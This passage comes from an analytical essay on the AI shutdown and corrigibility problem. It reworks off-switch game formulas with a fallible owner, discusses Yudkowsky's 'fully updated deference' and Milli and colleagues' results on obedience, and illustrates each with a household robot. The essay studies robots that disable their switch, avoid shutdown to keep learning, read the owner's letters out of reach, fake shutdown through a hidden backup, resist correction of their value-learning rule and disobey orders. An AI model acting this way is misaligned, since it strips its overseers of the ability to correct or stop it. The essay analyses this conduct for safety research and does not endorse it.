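- the average value of the plan if it is bad, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid U < 0]$, which is negative.

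If the robot acts, the plan goes ahead whether it is good or bad:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{act}] = P(U \geq 0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0] + P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U<0].$$

If it waits, a good plan goes ahead only when the owner is right, and a bad plan only when the owner is wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wait}] = P(U \geq 0)\,P(\text{correct} \mid U \geq 0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0] + P(U<0)\,P(\text{error} \mid U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U<0].$$

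Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting beats waiting when

$$P(U \geq 0)\,P(\text{error} \mid U \geq 0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0] + P(U<0)\,P(\text{correct} \mid U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U<0] > 0.$$

The first term is the good that the owner would prevent by mistake. The second, which is negative, is the harm that the owner would rightly prevent. As printed, the paper's Theorem 9 has one wrong subscript in the formula for waiting, and its Corollary 10 leaves out the term $P(U \geq 0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0]$. Taken literally, the corollary would mean that acting never beats waiting.

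The condition doesn't cover the robot's remaining option, switching itself off, which is worth zero. The robot waits only if waiting is worth more than acting and more than zero.

None of this requires the reversed utility functions, since splitting the original definition of Δ into good and bad plans gives the same result. The Harsanyi transformation is useful because it turns the problem into a game between rational players, to which the standard tools of game theory apply.

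The five numbers are not sufficient for every pattern of human error, although Wängberg and colleagues describe them that way. The formulas assume that, among bad plans, the owner is as likely to miss a large harm as a small one, and they make a similar assumption about good plans. Suppose a bad plan is equally likely to do 1 or 39 units of harm, so that the average is still 20. The owner misses the small harm 20% of the time and never misses the large one, so the average error rate is 10%. The formula for waiting gives an expected loss of 10% of 20, or 2, for each bad plan. The true expected loss is half of 20% of 1, or 0.1. The five numbers therefore make waiting look worse than it is when people are more careful with higher stakes. Weighting each mistake by the size of the loss when calculating the error rates corrects this.

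### How confident the robot has to be

Back in the study, the robot is 80% confident that the papers are rubbish. The owner now errs 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Acting is still worth 4. Waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 7.2 - 0.4 = 6.8.$$

The owner's mistakes have reduced the value of waiting from 8 to 6.8, but the robot still does better to wait.

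At 99% confidence the answer changes. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so the robot clears the study without asking. With a perfectly rational owner it would still have waited. To find where the change happens, let $p$ be the probability that the plan is good. The robot acts alone when the good lost to mistaken vetoes exceeds the harm that correct vetoes prevent:

$$p \times 0.1 \times 10 > (1-p) \times 0.9 \times 20.$$

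This simplifies to $p > 18(1-p)$, so the threshold is 18/19, or about 94.7%.

Waiting also has a lower threshold at $p = 2/11$, or about 18%, because it is worth more than zero only if $p \times 0.9 \times 10$ exceeds $(1-p) \times 0.1 \times 20$. A robot with less confidence in its plan switches itself off, because the risk of the owner allowing a bad plan by mistake is too great.

The range in which the robot waits narrows as the owner becomes less reliable:

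| Owner's error rate | Robot switches itself off below | Robot acts alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never |
| 1% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 57.1% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

At 50% the owner might as well toss a coin, and the robot never gains by asking.

If $G$ is the average gain from a good plan, $L$ the average loss from a bad one (as a positive number) and $\varepsilon$ the owner's error rate for both, the robot waits when

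$$\frac{L}{G}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;<\; \frac{p}{1-p} \;<\; \frac{L}{G}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the upper limit becomes $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. The robot then acts alone exactly when its own chance of being wrong, $1-p$, is smaller than the owner's. When the stakes are unequal, the robot weights the two error rates by the losses the errors would cause. For example, if losing the papers would reduce the owner's payoff by 200 instead of 20, the robot whose owner errs 10% of the time would keep asking until it was 99.4% confident.

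Uncertainty about values is therefore not enough to make an agent defer. Benavoli and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own model, in which the robot infers a person's utilities from a set of choices the person sends it. If the person makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but not sufficient. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

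The type of mistake matters too. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that the papers are rubbish. A cautious owner never allows a bad plan but vetoes a tenth of the good ones. A careless owner never vetoes a good plan but allows half of the bad ones. Acting is worth 9.7, waiting for the cautious owner is worth 8.9, and waiting for the careless owner is worth 9.8. The robot therefore defers to the careless owner but bypasses the cautious one, who would have caught every bad plan. Only mistaken vetoes give the robot a reason to disable the switch, because a robot that acts alone carries out all its bad plans anyway. The noisily rational formula obscures this because it doesn't let the two kinds of mistake vary independently.

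### The robot's estimate of human error

All five numbers are the robot's beliefs, and any of them may be wrong. Suppose the owner errs only 1% of the time, but the robot thinks it is 10%. At 97% confidence, the robot estimates that waiting is worth about 8.7 and acting 9.1, so it acts. Waiting would actually have been worth about 9.6. Suppose instead that the owner errs 40% of the time and the robot thinks it is 1%. At the same confidence, the robot defers, but waiting is actually worth only about 5.6, so the owner would have been better off with a robot that acted.

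A robot can also misunderstand a correct answer. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob always hears the answer correctly. But Rob might hear "yes" as "no", or the reverse. If Rob will do whatever it hears, a misheard answer has the same effect as a mistaken one, so the condition for acting alone applies. Under that condition, a 1.3% chance of mishearing is enough for Rob to book without asking, even if Alice is perfectly rational.

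It is hard for an agent to estimate how often a person errs, because it can't determine the error rate from the person's behaviour alone. If the owner in the study errs 10% of the time and a fifth of the robot's plans are bad, the owner will press the switch 26% of the time. A perfect owner would press it just as often if 26% of the plans were bad. The reversed utility functions are the most extreme case, because someone who always picks the best option according to $u$ behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option according to $-u$. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nothing can be learned about a person's reward function without assumptions about how the person is irrational. The designers therefore have to supply some of those assumptions, and part of the robot's reason to defer then depends on what the designers assumed.

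Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already made the agent's deference depend on the person's competence. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on human override, similarly treats the result as weaker when the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident. The reanalysis shows how much human error or agent confidence is enough to cancel the agent's incentive to defer, without introducing a new premise to attack.

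### Whether the two players are in conflict

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the off-switch game cooperative, while Wängberg and colleagues call it non-cooperative. In game theory, a cooperative game usually lets players make binding agreements, which neither version allows. The two groups instead disagree about whether the robot and the person want the same thing. Wängberg and colleagues argue that the robot and the person conflict when they have different ideas about what is good for the person.

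The payoffs support the Berkeley description. In all four subgames, the robot receives the plan's true value to the owner. The payoff of $-U$ belongs to the imaginary rational player who stands in for the owner's mistakes. The real owner still loses when a good plan doesn't go ahead, so in this sense "non-cooperative" is a misleading label for a robot that is trying to help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* likewise treats the original game as one with a common payoff, and attributes the Berkeley results to this shared payoff and the robot's uncertainty.

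The label fits the struggle over the off switch better. An owner who presses the switch believes that the robot should stop, and a robot that has disabled it has decided in advance that this belief isn't reliable enough to act on. Sharing a payoff doesn't settle who should have the final say. The owner also can't tell from the robot's refusal whether it has correctly allowed for human error or is overconfident. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers disagreed about an agent that ignores a shutdown command from someone who is likely to be wrong. Milli and her co-authors had treated this behavior as a feature, and Carey had treated it as a bug.

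## Learn first, then act: the problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, set out on Arbital as the "problem of fully updated deference", applies even if the owner makes no errors, knows exactly what they want and presses the switch only when they should. In the off-switch game, a robot that bypasses its owner has to act at once on what it already believes. Yudkowsky considers a robot that can stay on, look for evidence and act later. The more it has to learn, the more it gains by staying on, so its uncertainty can become a reason to avoid shutdown.

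### Three candidates and a hand near the switch

People usually turn a machine off because they think its goal is wrong and they know something about the right goal that the machine doesn't. Yudkowsky asks whether an agent could want to be turned off for the same reason. To represent the idea that its designers guessed its goal wrongly, the agent needs a meta-utility function, a rule that says which utility function is correct in each possible world. Arbital's companion page, *Moral uncertainty*, describes an agent for which eating cake has a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history, because historical facts determine which utility function is correct.

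Suppose the household robot's task is now to convert the study. It thinks the owner wants a workshop, a library or a guest bedroom. These correspond to three candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, each with a probability of one third. Each function assigns 1 to its own kind of room and 0 to the other two.

Yudkowsky assumes that no single outcome is nearly optimal for all the candidates. If $\mathbb{O}$ is the set of possible outcomes,

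$$\forall o_j \in \mathbb{O}\;\; \exists i:\;\; U_i(o_j) \ll \max_{o\in\mathbb{O}} U_i(o).$$

The assumption is that every outcome falls far short of the best achievable under at least one candidate. A room that is half library and half bedroom scores only 0.5, whichever the owner wants. Without this assumption, the robot could build a room that suited every candidate and wouldn't need to know which was right.

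The robot also believes that the owner knows which candidate is right. More precisely, it believes that if $U_i$ is correct, the owner will pursue goals $V_i$ whose best achievable result scores well under $U_i$. $V_i$ needn't match $U_i$ perfectly, and the owner needn't be skilled at achieving $V_i$.

Finally, the robot treats the owner's behaviour as evidence, as the coffee robot did. Suppose it finds a toolbox in the corridor and becomes fairly sure that the owner wants a workshop. When it starts putting up a workbench, the owner walks towards the off switch, and the robot concludes that it probably guessed wrong. Yudkowsky simplifies this to an agent that has ruled out $U_1$ and gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of 50% each.

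Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, relies on the same kind of inference. A shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing could end in catastrophe, especially if people can also express how worried they are. Thorstad argues that after such a request, many agents that would otherwise protect their off switch would prefer to be off.

### When shutting down wins

Yudkowsky first gives the agent five policies. The scores below are for the study and assume that an owner doing the work alone achieves 0.7 whichever room they want.

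| Policy | What the robot does | Score if the owner wants a library | Score if the owner wants a bedroom | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | Carries on with the workshop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_2$ | Builds a library | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\pi_3$ | Builds a bedroom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\pi_4$ | Does what is best on average, such as half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\pi_5$ | Shuts down and leaves the room to the owner | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

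Let $u_{\Delta U}$ be the outcome of $\pi_4$, where $\Delta U$ is Yudkowsky's symbol for the meta-utility function, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what people achieve on their own in the two cases. The agent prefers to shut down when

$$0.5\,U_2(u_{\Delta U}) + 0.5\,U_3(u_{\Delta U}) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3).$$

Here 0.5 < 0.7, so the robot shuts down. It could build a perfect library or a perfect bedroom, which the owner can't, but only the owner knows which room to build.

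That advantage grows with the number of candidates. With ten equally likely kinds of room, a guess is worth 0.1, while the owner's work is still worth 0.7. Yudkowsky thinks a realistic meta-utility function would cover a very wide range of candidates, which favours shutting down. Inverse reinforcement learning helps too, because it assumes that people's behaviour tends to serve the correct utility function.

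The inequality can also fail. In Yudkowsky's example, the only candidates for what matters are a universe full of paperclips and a universe full of staples. An agent that makes half of each scores 0.5 whichever is right. Humans would not plausibly turn anything like half the universe into paperclips, even if paperclips were what mattered, so the agent would do better to stay on.

### The sixth policy

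Yudkowsky then adds $\pi_6$, in which the robot avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as possible about which utility function is correct, and optimises the result. The robot keeps out of the owner's reach, reads their letters and sees which furniture catalogues they leave open. Suppose this evidence identifies the correct function nine times out of ten and the robot has to guess the rest of the time. Learning first is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 0.7 for shutting down.

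Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this same use of other evidence as a limitation of their model. But that evidence can also come from the robot's owner. The robot can learn by watching its owner while avoiding the off switch, and its calculation already includes what it learned from seeing them walk towards the switch.

The evidence doesn't have to be very good. Learning first beats shutting down if the chance of settling the question is above 40%. If the robot can also change its mind and shut down later, any chance at all is enough. This follows from Good's theorem on free evidence, which Neth writes as

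$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\cdot\mid E)}[f] \;\;\geq\;\; \max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[f].$$

Here $p$ stands for the agent's probabilities, $E$ is a piece of evidence it might receive, and $f$ is an action it might take. The left-hand side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. If shutting down is available both now and later, learning first is worth at least as much as shutting down now. In the study, the robot would build the right room nine times out of ten and hand over to the owner the tenth time, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

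Gathering evidence takes time, though. If each week without a usable room lowers the value of waiting by 0.05, the robot's advantage of 0.27 disappears after a little over five weeks. Staying on may also be dangerous, which makes Thorstad's point about the request relevant. Suppose the owner's alarm makes the robot think that staying on might burn the house down, an outcome it scores at −10. A probability of 2.3% is enough to make $\pi_6$ worth less than shutting down. But the robot can avoid most of that risk by leaving the tools alone while it reads. The request is therefore a good reason to stop building the workshop, but it is a reason to shut down only if the robot is dangerous even when it sits still or would still be dangerous after it had finished learning.

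### Why the agent resists before it has learned anything

Yudkowsky argues that the problem starts long before the agent has run out of things to learn, although the term "fully updated" suggests otherwise. When the owner walks towards the switch, the robot hasn't read any letters and its probabilities are still 50–50. If it compares only the five policies, it shuts down. If it can also foresee that it will learn, it compares 0.7 with 0.95 and keeps away from the switch.

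Not every value-learning agent looks ahead in this way. *IRL and VOI* (for inverse reinforcement learning and value of information), an essay the researcher Paul Christiano wrote for Arbital, describes a robot that has to deliver a package. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the package at home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. A simple design finds the most likely reward function and maximises it, so the robot sets off for the user's home. Its route passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If the user sees the robot, they may redirect it to the office, and the reward function it is maximising gives an office delivery a score of 0. By that function, meeting the user is worth 0.6 and a detour that avoids them is worth 1, so the robot will give up as much as 0.4 in reward to avoid being corrected.

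One of Christiano's two remedies is to give the robot a fixed, indirect definition of its values as whatever utility the evidence supports, including evidence it has yet to receive. The detour is then worth 0.6 and the meeting 1, so the robot seeks the user out. This definition plays the same role as Yudkowsky's meta-utility function. It stops the robot from avoiding information, but it also makes the robot count what it will learn later as a benefit of staying on. If the user could switch the robot off as well as redirect it, the robot would do best to hear the instruction from where the user couldn't reach it.

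Christiano's other remedy is for the robot to learn users' preferences about its conduct, just as it learns their preferences about packages. Most users would say a robot shouldn't avoid them to escape correction. What the robot learns then works more like a set of instructions than a theory of what the user values. Christiano considered both remedies workable.

### The premises behind the anticipation argument

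Yudkowsky offers three premises to make the argument "slightly less informal". The first is that Bayesians don't update in a predictable direction. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents can do every kind of thinking people can, at least as well as people do. The third is that such agents will look to us as if they have coherent probabilities and utilities, because they will have eliminated any strategy so bad that even we can see a better one. If people can predict that the agent will end up wanting to run things without interference, the agent can predict it too, and a Bayesian that can predict its later conclusion should already hold it.

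The first premise is true only of averages. According to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, no plan for gathering evidence can shift one's beliefs, on average, in a chosen direction. The most likely direction can still be predictable. A robot that is 90% sure of the library and about to learn the truth has a 90% chance of rising to 100% confidence and a 10% chance of dropping to zero, so its expected confidence stays at 90%.

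In the study, the robot can't predict which room the letters will favour. It expects to become certain of the library 45% of the time, certain of the bedroom 45% of the time, and to stay at 50–50 otherwise, which averages out at its present 50%. But it can predict its later attitude to the switch, because once it is certain of either room, it will prefer its own work, worth 1, to the owner's, worth 0.7. So the conclusion follows from ordinary planning and doesn't require any predictable change in the robot's beliefs about values.

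Yudkowsky's statement that the agent behaves as if it had already updated is therefore too strong for this example. A robot that had read the letters would start on the shelves or the bed, but this robot, which hasn't read them, starts on neither. For corrigibility, what matters is that both robots treat the off switch the same way. His statement does hold when people can predict the agent's final goal itself. If anyone who knew the robot's design could tell that the letters would lead it to make a guest bedroom, a robot with the same foresight would be nearly certain today that a guest bedroom was the goal.

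Yudkowsky acknowledges that the premise about advanced agents is stronger than the argument needs. An agent could predict that it will know more next month without being smarter than people in general, and Yudkowsky thinks even reasoning below human level might be enough. An agent that couldn't plan that far ahead would shut down in the study example. If it gained that ability, it might stop accepting shutdown even though its values hadn't changed, so good behaviour in a weaker agent is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

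The premise about coherence is more open to doubt. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case and real agents can at best approximate it. For an agent that gives any probability to a failed update, refusing free evidence is sometimes rational. Neth uses this to argue that an AI might not bother to consult people, but the same doubt also makes $\pi_6$ less attractive. In the study, the doubt must be large to change the robot's choice. If a failed update means that the robot builds the wrong room, it prefers to shut down only when it puts the chance of failure above 26%.

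### Three attempts to keep the agent uncertain

If learning is the problem, designers might try to build an agent that expects to learn nothing more. Yudkowsky considers three versions of this idea and argues that each removes something deference depends on.

The robot accepts shutdown only because it thinks the owner will make a library if a library is right and a bedroom if a bedroom is right. If so, the robot can learn which is right by watching what the owner does. The designers could make the robot believe that observation can't reveal which room the owner wants, but that would contradict its belief that the owner will choose well.

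One possible gap is that the owner might not show what they want until the robot is off. The robot would then miss the evidence whether it shut down or openly stayed on, but it could get the evidence by only appearing to shut down. Yudkowsky mentions a version of this trick in a note, where an AI makes a hidden backup of itself and lets people turn off the original.

Alternatively, the designers could make the robot believe that people behave in much the same way whichever utility function is correct. Suppose the owner, left alone, would put up some shelves and a sofa bed in either case, and the result would score 0.7 as a library and 0.7 as a bedroom. The robot learns nothing from watching the owner, and it still expects them to do well. But this room does well under both candidates, which breaks the assumption that no outcome is good for all of them. A robot that is better at carpentry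 could build a version worth 0.8 under each without knowing which is right, so it has no reason to leave the work to its owner. Yudkowsky says only that an agent could "probably" do better than people in such a case. The argument depends on the agent's skill, since a robot that could manage no more than 0.6 would still shut down.

The third version is uncertainty that no evidence could resolve. *Moral uncertainty* describes a fair quantum coin that is flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. $U_1$ is correct if the coin landed heads, and $U_2$ is correct if it landed tails. Because the agent can never learn the result, it will replace the two candidates with their average, $0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$, as any agent can when it has nothing more to learn about its reward. Its goal is then fixed, and its remaining uncertainty has no effect on how it treats the switch.

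Such an agent also loses its reason to rely on people. If a coin toss whose result has been lost determines whether the study should be a library or a bedroom, the owner doesn't know the answer either. The owner's choice will match the coin half the time, scoring 0.7 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.35. The robot can score 0.5 by building half of each.

The averaging step requires exact probabilities. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a single precise utility model of human preferences is unrealistic, and an agent without enough information for exact probabilities should use a set of probabilities. Suppose the robot's probability for the library is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A library is then worth somewhere in that range, a half-and-half room is worth 0.5, and the robot may have no preference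 between the two. It no longer has a single fixed goal, but having no preference is not a reason to let the owner decide, especially when the owner knows nothing about the coin. Neth adds that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes avoid free information. That would equally weaken the cases for learning first and for asking the owner.

### Changing the rule that turns evidence into values

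So far, the right answer has been among the robot's candidates. If the robot learns that the owner wants a library and builds a very good one, the owner's main complaint would be that it disregarded the switch. The problem is more serious if the meta-utility function is wrong.

Suppose the owner wants the study left as it is. The designers never thought of that, so the robot considers only workshops, libraries and bedrooms, and it decides among them by what the owner writes and buys. The owner once told a relative, out of politeness, that a guest bedroom would be lovely. After reading everything, the robot is sure the owner wants a bedroom. When the owner walked towards the switch to keep the study as it was, the robot could only infer that they didn't want a workshop. More evidence won't help, because the robot can only use it to choose among three options, all of them wrong. Astral Codex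 Ten gives the similar example of an AI that is determined to make paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour.

Yudkowsky uses $T$ for the utility function an agent would have after taking in all the evidence it can reasonably get, and $V$ for what people really value. He expected $T$ to be very far from $V$ for any meta-utility function that people knew how to write down in 2017. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then be as corrigible as one that had the fixed goal $T$ from the start. Some gaps between $T$ and $V$ would be harmless. The best achievable outcome might be the same under both, or the agent's goal might be a limited task that leaves the rest of the world alone. The agent might also expect people to find its results good enough not to object, or expect to lose more from a conflict than it could gain.

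A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, divides value learning into an easy step and a hard one. The easy step is to learn about the world, including what people want. Even an agent with the wrong goal will do this, because it helps the agent deceive people. The hard step is to write a rule, called a meta-utility function, that picks out people's values from everything the agent knows and makes those values its goal. An alien species would use the same Bayes' rule for learning but would write a different meta-utility function. Programmers might have to define "human" in advance so that the agent could find the humans in its model of the world.

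Yudkowsky thinks a correct meta-utility function would probably be much shorter than a full description of human values, and so may be easier to write. One informal candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but nobody had turned it into a simple formula. If someone found a correct meta-utility function, Yudkowsky says, designers could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. It would even learn to be careful from ordinary facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that another month of study would make it better at its job.

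Without such a rule, designers will want to be able to correct the one they have, and the agent has a reason to stop them. Suppose the owner calls in an engineer to add "leave the study alone" to the robot's list of candidates. The robot judges the change by its present rule, under which leaving the study alone scores 0 whether the owner wants a library or a bedroom. It expects 0.95 if it keeps that rule and less if the engineer changes it, because it might then leave the study alone. Soares and colleagues described this problem for an agent that protects a fixed utility function. Here the agent protects the rule by which it learns its values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, made a similar point about agents that acquire their values gradually. Under most value systems, an agent would act to prevent further changes to its values, and one that learns them while it operates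 has plenty of opportunity to interfere with the process.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* ends by suggesting that designers might use what they know about human utility to choose a prior that favours deference. That could make an agent more willing to consult people at the start. But it helps against $\pi_6$ only if the agent expects the prior to still influence its beliefs after it has gathered the evidence it plans to gather.

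### A corrected AI after the shutdown

In $\pi_5$, the agent shuts down and people manage without it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objected that after a shutdown people would almost certainly have help from a later AI, quite possibly an improved and restarted version of the one they had turned off.

In the study, the owner might have the robot repaired and put it back to work. Suppose a certain repair would raise the value of shutting down from 0.7 to 0.98. Shutting down now would then beat learning first, which is worth 0.95, and the robot should let the owner reach the switch. If the repair is uncertain and the owner would otherwise work alone and achieve 0.7, the probability of a repair has to be above 89% for shutting down now to be better.

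The robot could still learn first and shut down only if the letters left it unsure, which would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.998. But the advantage over immediate shutdown has shrunk from 0.27 to 0.018. Delay reduces the value by 0.05 a week, so waiting two and a half days would cancel that advantage.

The comment therefore weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion considerably, as long as the robot believes the 0.98 figure. That depends on what needs correcting. If the fault is a slow processor or an unsteady arm, the robot, by its own rule, counts the repair as an improvement. If the fault is in the meta-utility function, the repaired robot might leave the study alone, and the present robot scores that outcome at 0. People most need the switch in this second case, where the robot is least likely to think well of its replacement. The commenter recognised that it is hard to work out when an agent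 should trust a new version of itself.

### An agent that expects to be wrong

Yudkowsky thinks an agent needs a meta-utility function to want to be off for the same reasons that people want it off, but that having one is not enough. People who reach for the switch think the agent will still be wrong after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that they are reaching for the switch. The agent would also need to believe this about itself.

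It is hard to see how an ordinary Bayesian could distrust its own updated estimate. Suppose the robot has read everything, taken the owner's protests into account, and is 95% sure of the bedroom. To prefer shutdown, it would have to think its conclusion had less than a 70% chance of being right, but the 95% is already its estimate of that chance. If the protests were a reason for less confidence, it would have lowered the figure when it updated on them, and it would trust the new figure. If the evidence left it only 60% sure, it would shut down, but only because of the uncertainty it started with.

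Telling the robot that it reasons badly doesn't solve this either. If it believed that its conclusions about the study were wrong 95% of the time, it would build a library whenever it concluded "bedroom", and expect 0.95 again. With only two candidates, it would prefer the owner's 0.7 only if it thought its conclusions were right between 30% and 70% of the time. Reversing its conclusions is less useful with more candidates, because ruling out one answer still leaves many others.

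Yudkowsky suggests that the agent might need a belief about its own flaws that survives any attempt to reason around it, and compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. You are in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, who is an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Deciding on either city therefore gives you a reason to choose the other. Taking the warning into account doesn't help, because Death's prediction already accounts for how you respond to it.

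The corrigible agent would be in a similar position with its values. Whatever it concluded about the correct utility function, at any level of reflection, it would expect that conclusion to be wrong and people's own efforts to do better. It would take their attempt to shut it down as a sign of its error. The traveller can only choose between two cities, but the agent could also shut down, and its self-doubt would have to rule out every option except that one. Decision theories differ on what the traveller should do, and some non-standard ones can represent the problem well. Yudkowsky offered the comparison as a direction for research and was not sure that any of these theories could be adapted for corrigibility.

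## Inferring preferences from orders: how obedience falls with learning and with a wrong model

An agent can learn enough from a person's orders to overrule that person. Milli and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the off-switch game, noted that the earlier paper treated the agent's uncertainty in the abstract. In their model, the agent learns what the person wants from a series of orders and uses what it has learned to decide whether to follow the next one.

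### A robot that can decline an order

Milli and colleagues call their model a supervision POMDP. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of repeated decisions by an agent that can't see everything that matters.) At each step the person orders an action, and the agent then chooses which action to take. As in CIRL, both receive the same reward and only the person knows what it depends on, but here the person may give bad orders.

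The reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a).$$

The features $\phi$ describe what action $a$ does in situation $s$, such as how much fresh air it lets into a room. The weights $\theta$, which the agent doesn't know, represent how much the person cares about each feature.

For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues simplify this to a repeated game in which each situation is independent of the last, so the agent's action doesn't affect the choices it faces later. The orders also keep coming whatever the agent does. The game therefore has no order to switch off for good, and the closest equivalent is an order to do nothing for one round. It also has no equivalent of the learn-first policy, because an agent gains no extra information by disobeying. The results describe when an agent follows instructions, and they apply to shutdown only insofar as a shutdown command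 is like any other instruction.

Two quantities describe the agent's behaviour at step $n$. Its obedience is the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following the order:

$$\text{advantage}_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, \text{agent's action}) - R(s_n, \text{order})\big].$$

A blindly obedient agent has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. An agent can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

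### Why obedience falls

Suppose every morning the owner tells the household robot to open or close the study window. The owner either always wants it open or always wants it closed. The right position is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One order in ten is a slip. The robot knows this error rate and initially assigns equal probability to the two preferences.

If the first order is to open the window, the robot becomes 90% confident that the owner wants it open, and it obeys. If the second order is to close it, the two orders cancel out, so the robot has no reason to prefer either position and obeys again. But if the first two orders are to open the window and the third is to close it, the robot is still 90% confident in "open", so it ignores the third order.

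Over all possible sequences, the robot disobeys the third order 9% of the time. It corrects a slip 8.1% of the time, and 0.9% of the time it ignores a right order because the owner slipped on the first two. Its obedience is 91% and its advantage is 0.072. Eventually it becomes certain of the owner's preference, follows the 90% of orders that are right and ignores the rest, for an advantage of 0.1.

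Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They show in Theorem 1 that the best possible agent acts on its posterior mean of $\theta$ and does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward is $\phi^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{orders so far}]$. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is always one of its options.

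Theorem 2 covers any agent that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ that converges to the truth. The agent's advantage approaches its maximum, and its obedience approaches the probability that the person's order is optimal. In the limit, the agent obeys an order only when it would have taken the same action anyway.

By Theorem 3, the best agent always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If the person never errs, the latest order is optimal under every $\theta$ that the agent still considers possible, so the agent has no reason to overrule it. Conversely, if the best agent always obeys, its advantage is zero. By Theorem 2, its advantage approaches the maximum, so the maximum must also be zero, which means that the person's orders cannot be improved.

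An agent can gain more in the long run from overruling a less reliable person, but it also learns more slowly from them. With an owner who errs 40% of the time, the window robot would eventually obey only 60% of orders and have an advantage of 0.4, but reaching that point would take many more mornings. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same trade-off.

These theorems depend on the agent having a good model. The agent's prior must include the true $\theta$, its features must cover everything the person cares about, and its account of human error must be right. Milli and colleagues call their analysis naive in this respect, because they think an agent's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong.

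### Missing and extra features

In the simulations, the agent chooses among 10 actions on the basis of 10 features, and the person is noisily rational with $\beta = 2$. The weights and the features are random draws from normal distributions. The agent estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, so it ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. With the right features, this agent does better than a blindly obedient one, and its obedience falls until it follows only optimal orders.

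Milli and colleagues then changed the number of features in the agent's model. With features missing, the agent was less obedient than one with the correct model, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that the person would have been better off with a machine that always obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, the agent was more obedient than one with the correct model and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

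The window example shows why a missing feature does harm. Suppose the owner likes fresh air but can't work when there is drilling in the street, which happens one day in five. They always give the right order, which is to open the window on quiet days and close it on noisy ones. The robot's model has a feature for air but none for noise, and it still assumes that one order in ten is a mistake. Because the robot hears four orders to open the window for every order to close it, it becomes certain that the owner wants the window open and treats every noisy-day order as a mistake. It disobeys 20% of the orders, all of them correct, and earns 0.8 a day, where blind obedience would have earned 1. Milli and colleagues write that the "autonomy advantage" can easily become a loss like this one, which they call "the rebellion regret."

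Extra features have the opposite effect because they give the agent more ways to make sense of an order. If the model had features for noise, temperature and the neighbour's cat, an order to close the window might be about any of them, and the robot would have less reason to treat it as a mistake. The robot would gradually learn from orders that the cat doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model. This helps only with features that someone thinks to include or that the agent can construct for itself.

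### A wrong error rate

An agent may have the right features but be wrong about how often people make mistakes. By Theorem 5, this error never changes what the maximum-likelihood agent does, but it can change what the Bayes-optimal agent does.

The probability that a noisily rational person gives each order depends on the weights only through the ratio $\theta/\beta$. If the agent's $\beta$ is twice the true value, its estimate of every weight will also be twice as large. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which action scores highest, so the agent behaves as it would have with the right $\beta$.

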